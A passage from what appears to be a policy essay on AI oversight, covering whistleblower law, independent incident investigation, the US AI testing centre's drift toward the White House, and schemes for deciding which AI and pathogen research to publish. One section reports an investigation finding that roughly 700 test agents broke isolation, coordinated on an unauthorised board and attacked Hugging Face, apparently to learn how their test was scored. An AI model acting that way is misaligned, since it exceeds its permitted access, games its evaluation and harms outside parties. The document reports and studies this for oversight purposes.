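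This procedure broke down in 2019, after an intelligence officer complained about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it on time, because the Justice Department had advised that the law did not require him to. The committees received it weeks later, only after the inspector general told them it existed.

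Protection means nobody may lawfully punish her for the report. If the agency revoked her clearance in revenge, she would lose her job at once. She generally could not sue and would have to seek a remedy from inspectors general. Ordinary defence contractors have stronger rights. An engineer at a military headquarters, outside the intelligence agencies, could report wrongdoing to any member of Congress and go to court over retaliation if the Pentagon did not remedy it. She would still have to keep classified details from anyone not authorised to receive them.

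The rule against classifying information to conceal lawbreaking does not protect someone with access to classified information who makes it public, because that person has no right to decide alone that a secret is improper. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to more than five years in prison for giving journalists a single report on Russian election hacking.

Her position is worse if the surveillance is legal. If the officials had bought the journalists' location data from a broker, under a contract that allowed any lawful use, she would have no violation of law to report. If the contract forbade the surveillance, she could try to call it an abuse of authority, but an inspector general might not agree. SB 53 protects some employees who warn about AI, but mainly those who report catastrophic risks or breaches of SB 53 itself. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American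 AI Act* (2026) mentions whistleblower protections in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, but the Act's official summary lists none. Leicht wants stronger protection that expressly includes people who work where AI companies and the defence establishment meet.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

When something goes wrong inside a company, outsiders can sometimes learn the facts much faster. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the incident, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August.

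METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that most seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas early reports had described them as hunting for the answers. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive for the attack.

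This was a good model for an inquiry in some ways. METR had the expertise to understand how the agents reasoned and worked together, it did not answer to the team that had run the test, and it published within weeks. But METR cannot compel anyone to give it records, so an inquiry like this needs the company's cooperation. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could hardly hide it. A company whose failure nobody else had noticed would have much less reason to invite METR to investigate.

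Leicht suggests a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. It can issue subpoenas but does not regulate airlines, so it has no past regulatory decisions to defend. He wants independent evaluators to have the same powers. If they became better at testing models than the NSA, he argues, intelligence agencies could no longer claim that only they understood the risks.

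Such an investigator would help most with accidents at companies. The transportation board does not normally investigate crashes of military or intelligence aircraft, and an AI version would probably have the same limit unless Congress decided otherwise. METR could examine 1,200 agents because their messages were on a private company's computers. To investigate an agency's targeting system the same way, METR would need staff with security clearances, a legal right to the logs and permission to publish a report with the secrets removed.

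### The government's own testing centre

The US government's civilian AI testers have moved closer to the White House. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre.

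In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carries the story, also describes a weak institution. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then the head of its parent institute has also run the centre.

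Neither report shows that anyone changed a test result. Supporters of the move argue that being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and it plainly needs money. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the technology industry, or exaggerate a danger to punish a company the president dislikes. An informal arrangement makes either kind of pressure harder to trace, because there may be no written order for an inspector general or a committee to find.

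In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. When they were public, outsiders could compare the centre's findings with what the administration then did. In car safety, by contrast, government engineers crash cars into walls and publish the results, so buyers and manufacturers can check whether a rating makes sense.

The White House has not yet published its framework for reviewing models, so the centre's reports would be one of the few ways to judge whether officials treat companies alike. According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act would have given the centre a permanent basis in law and had the commerce secretary appoint its director. That would have made the centre harder to abolish, but the director would still have depended on a member of the president's cabinet for the job. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish results,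 with only the dangerous details removed, would do more for the centre's independence.

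## Which AI work to publish, regulate or classify

A testing centre that publishes its results without the dangerous details must first decide which details are dangerous. Companies, journals and intelligence agencies have to make the same decision about other AI work. How much they should hold back depends partly on how long secrecy can keep dangerous AI from attackers, and experts disagree about that.

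### Limit the spread of AI, or prepare for it?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, an approach they call nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They would let a dual-use technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They consider the cases in between debatable.

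They think AI helps attackers more than defenders, both in biology and in critical infrastructure. A virus multiplies while scientists are still working on a vaccine, and power and water companies may run flawed software for years because they can't shut down their plants to fix it. They therefore propose tracking AI chips, protecting model weights and research ideas, and verifying the identity of people who want a model's help with work such as virology.

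The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that if only a few companies can build powerful models, a single theft of weights or a flaw in one widely used model can leave everyone unprotected. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks happen. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but email filters and browsers can block the fraud.

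Part of the disagreement is about how long restrictions can last. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium, and report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has no physical bottleneck like uranium and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. The correlation doesn't show that chips will remain a barrier, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Still, a delay of a few months can matter if defenders use the time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

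The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI that finds software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have outperformed unaided experts for years and anyone can download them, yet they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Project Glasswing gives each side some support, because Claude found many real flaws but maintainers have been slow to fix them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient, while Narayanan and Kapoor concede that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended. They differ mainly on whether money and effort can protect these institutions and systems before attackers reach them.

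The case for restricting AI to prevent biological attacks depends largely on what attackers lack. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people in 1995. They fear that AI could guide a similar group to something far worse. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a group would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make these harder to obtain without restricting AI, for example by having DNA suppliers screen orders.

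Neither plan deals well with a powerful government that misuses AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such governments to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance, which does little to protect a government's own citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about mass surveillance and authoritarianism than about AI catastrophes, and warn that enforcing nonproliferation could lead governments to control what research people may share. But even if everyone had a good model, they would not have the government's data or know what officials do with it.

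### Three schemes for sorting research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. At L0, researchers publish their code, data, evaluation methods and overall results. At L1, they publish the same material but redact dangerous prompts, weights or attack details, and record why. At L2, they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders who try to repeat or break the result. At L3, they immediately announce the work and the reason for delay, then release the rest once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

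A committee decides on each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. The members must write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of restriction applies, and when to reconsider. A public log lists the level, the type of material withheld, the review date and the members' names. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee that hears the challenge must be new.

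Every level of the ladder makes the existence of the work public, so an agency that followed it could not hide a whole programme. But Navaie wrote the ladder for researchers and doesn't discuss misuse of AI by states, and no law requires an agency to follow it. Controlled access could even give the material to the agency most likely to misuse it. A committee can reduce this risk by considering its own government when it asks who could misuse the work.

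Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, gives reviewers five things to assess: how much harm the knowledge could do, how soon, how easily people could get it, how much skill they would need, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. Reviewers are also asked to consider the type and likelihood of harm, whether it is permanent, and whether victims could respond to it, trace its source and obtain redress. Hagendorff sets no weights or thresholds, so two reviewers could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to publish.

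Hagendorff also ranks publications by how much they reveal, from an idea through pseudocode (an outline of a program's steps), a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a finished product. The ranking is useful because researchers can often publish some of their work and withhold the rest. The creators of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published pseudocode but kept the full code private to protect online poker.

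Writing about intelligence agencies, Hagendorff argues that ethics may require people to speak openly about what they do with AI, so that elected overseers can judge whether it is legitimate. But Hagendorff also proposes a central state AI agency that would keep some information classified. That agency could help officials hide their own misuse of AI. Victims of a secret programme can neither trace the harm nor complain about it, so reviewers should ask about redress when they consider secrecy as well as publication.

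The third scheme covers only biology. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the vast majority of biological data open and restricting a narrow category of new data about viruses. They would sort data into Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
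|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with verified identities and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Users with approval for the specific use, in a secure environment |
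| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than natural ones | Users who pass screening first, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. They could not export the weights of a model they trained there on highly hazardous data.

Some evidence suggests that controlling data works. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained it further on such viruses, and it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. So leaving data out of an open model gives little protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on it. Bloomfield and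 colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If that works widely, the scheme would have to restrict more data or would protect less.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write rules binding both private laboratories and those with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to someone other than their funder. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), expresses doubt that a panel would act fast enough. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using early data well before the World Health Organization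 declared a pandemic in March. An exception that took effect automatically when health authorities reported a new human virus would avoid much of a panel's delay.

The scheme has no rule for a government that wants a biological weapon. Such a government could produce its own data in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a large biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. The board's independence would help mainly if the board could also inspect government laboratories.

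### Seven kinds of AI work

**Safety research** has a strong case for openness, because outsiders need to check whether a safety method works. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but such checks are probably uncommon. Navaie also wants journals, funders and regulators to require them when a company relies on research to justify releasing a model. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that defensive research can also teach attackers, so keeping some details secret makes sense. Researchers who find a new way around a model's safeguards could describe the weakness immediately and publish the working attack after the developer has fixed it.

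**Training methods** that speed up progress are harder to assign to one of these categories. Hendrycks and colleagues count research ideas and model weights as the most sensitive information in AI. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread. They add that if only a few companies have the expertise, only their staff will have the deep access that some safety research needs. Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period, a form of regulation that would apply whether or not a company published its methods.

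Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour publishing model weights, because it promotes competition and gives defenders good tools. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They propose that companies secure such weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, but not against the most capable states, because that would mean removing many foreign researchers, who would take their talent abroad. They say Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has gone further and suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this would alarm China and invite hostile countermeasures.

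The **results of dangerous-capability tests** often warn of a danger and also show how to cause it. Senator Budd wants the government to publish its tests so that others can act on the warnings. Hendrycks and colleagues want the government to test safeguards by law, partly because much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified and would have to stay secret. Navaie would require every report to state what threat the testers considered, what limits they worked under and what counted as success. Navaie would also require a public summary, even if the full attack stayed restricted.

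People who find **software flaws with AI models** usually tell the maker first and publish later. Narayanan and Kapoor would also pay more people to find and report flaws. In 2014, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argued for keeping some flaws secret because disclosing them can mean losing intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack. The risk of secrecy became clear in 2017, when someone leaked a tool for attacking Windows that the NSA had kept for years. Other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a repair two months before WannaCry, but many victims had not installed it, so the case also supports Hendrycks and colleagues' point about slow repairs.

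Experts disagree about when to regulate **biological data and models**. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that governments should better understand what biological models can do before regulating them. Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, told Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that people are constantly surprised by what AI can do, so it is worth preparing for the worst case without being sure it will happen. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes basing access to the models on each tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. The case for complete secrecy is strongest for instructions that would help someone make a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues note that scientists already share such instructions only with vetted people.

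**Government agencies that use AI** often prefer to hide facts about their systems, such as their existence, rules and error rates. Hagendorff favours openness about these facts, while Senator Slotkin's bill would ban some military uses. SyRI, a Dutch government system, combined records from several agencies to look for welfare fraud. The government refused to publish the warning signs SyRI looked for, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

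### A method that halves the cost of training

If a company discovered how to train a frontier model with half the usual computing power, the hazardous details would be the code, settings and explanation that let others do the same. A criminal gang still couldn't afford to train a frontier model if the company published them, since a model that had cost $1 billion to train would still cost $500 million. But if ten more discoveries each halved the cost again, it would fall below $1 million. The combined effect would eventually be large if the company published every method because each made little difference by itself.

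Announcing that the method exists is less dangerous, although rivals would learn that the search is worthwhile. Regulators need to know about it because their rules depend on the number of calculations used in training. A developer whose model used to take 1.5 × 10^26 calculations could now train an equally capable one with 0.75 × 10^26 and escape the heaviest duties under California's SB 53.

The company's managers would authorise the work, and trade secret law would protect it. The government generally could not classify it unless the company had developed it under a government contract. If officials asked the company to keep the work secret anyway, the company should record who asked and on what legal basis.

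Level L3 of the ladder suits this case. The company would announce roughly how much it had saved, show the method to an outside evaluator in confidence and set a date to reconsider publication. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably want a long delay. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could defeat nonproliferation, so they would want governments to spend the delay improving defences. If a government laboratory made the discovery and classified it, outsiders would underestimate what the government's models could do. The legislators who oversee the laboratory should at least know that the method exists and who is using it.

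### A test that shows a model can design a pathogen

Suppose testers find that a model can design a virus that spreads more easily than its natural relatives. The hazardous details are the design, the prompts that produced it and any laboratory data from testing it. Such data would probably belong in BDL-4. By Hagendorff's criteria, the potential harm is of the largest kind because it could affect whole societies. How soon the harm could occur depends on who has the model, and an attacker would still need laboratory skill.

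When testers find that a model has a dangerous biological ability, the public should learn which model it is, who tested it, how confident the testers are and what the developer has done about it. These facts are of little use to attackers if the developer keeps the weights private and has already blocked the ability. If the weights are public, attackers can learn from an announcement which model to download, so testers should first warn the developer, health authorities and DNA suppliers, and publish after a short, fixed delay.

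They should also state their doubts, because a design that looks dangerous on a computer may not work. Making the virus to find out would create the danger they are worried about. They can test the model on harmless stand-ins, such as viruses that infect only bacteria, but success there doesn't prove that a human virus would work.

If a company ran the test, its safety policy should say who approved it and what result would stop a release. A government agency can lawfully classify its own test, but it should still disclose that it does such tests, which official authorised them and under what policy. Disclosure matters because the Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective purposes, and defensive research can begin with the same experiment as a weapons programme. An inspector therefore needs to know what the agency did with the design afterwards. At L2, a biologist with security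 clearance but no job at the agency could examine the full record.

### A model that ranks citizens for investigation

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to rank citizens by how likely they are to be committing fraud, and investigates those at the top. The hazardous details are people's personal records and the exact signals that would help someone avoid detection. The agency can still publish at L1 that the system exists, who supplies it, what types of data it uses, which law permits it and which official approved it.

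The agency can also publish error rates. Suppose it investigates the 10,000 highest-ranked people and finds fraud in 500 cases, so 95% of them are innocent. To judge whether the ranking helps, the agency could also investigate 1,000 people chosen at random. If it finds 40 cases of fraud among them, the ranking has only raised the success rate from 4% to 5%. These figures don't help fraudsters, but a legislator might decide from them that the system isn't worth its cost. The agency should also publish the figures for different groups of people, because a tolerable average can hide a very high error rate for one minority.

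Sometimes the signals a model uses are themselves evidence of misuse, such as when attending a demonstration raises someone's score. An agency could call such a signal a sensitive detail and redact it, so an independent auditor needs access to the whole model and its logs, and must be free to tell the public about any signal that has no lawful purpose. The agency should also tell people that the model selected them, at the latest when it acts against them or closes the case, unless a judge allows a delay.

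An intelligence agency may well need to hide whom it is investigating and how it got their data, but it can disclose the authority for a programme without exposing an operation. For example, Congress debates the rules of Section 702 in public while the NSA keeps its targets secret.

### A suggested treatment for each kind of work

| Kind of work | Likely treatment | Reason | Check required |
|---|---|---|---|
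| Safety research | Publish, but hold back working attacks until a fix exists | Others need to test the methods and use them | Independent replication and a public log of what researchers withhold |
| Training methods | Let companies publish or delay, and don't classify private work | Rivals will probably rediscover them, but a delay can give defenders time | A confidential report to regulators and a date for review |
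| Weights | Publish unless the model adds a catastrophic ability, and otherwise limit access to vetted users | Nobody can recall published weights | Outside tests before release, with reasons and an appeal if the government restricts the model |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Publish the finding and general method, but restrict prompts and designs | The public can judge developers and regulators without a recipe | An outside expert who sees the full record |
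| Software flaws found by models | Tell the maker at once and publish after a repair or a deadline | Users stay exposed while a flaw remains secret | Approval from outside the spy agency for every flaw the government keeps, and a published count |
| Biological data and models | Keep most of them open and control a narrow band | A few kinds of data may help a model design dangerous viruses | An independent board with deadlines, appeals and a fast exception for outbreaks |
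| Government uses | Publish their existence, legal authority, rules and error rates, but protect personal data and active cases | Secrecy does not take the tool away from officials who misuse it | An auditor with access to the logs, and notice to the people affected |
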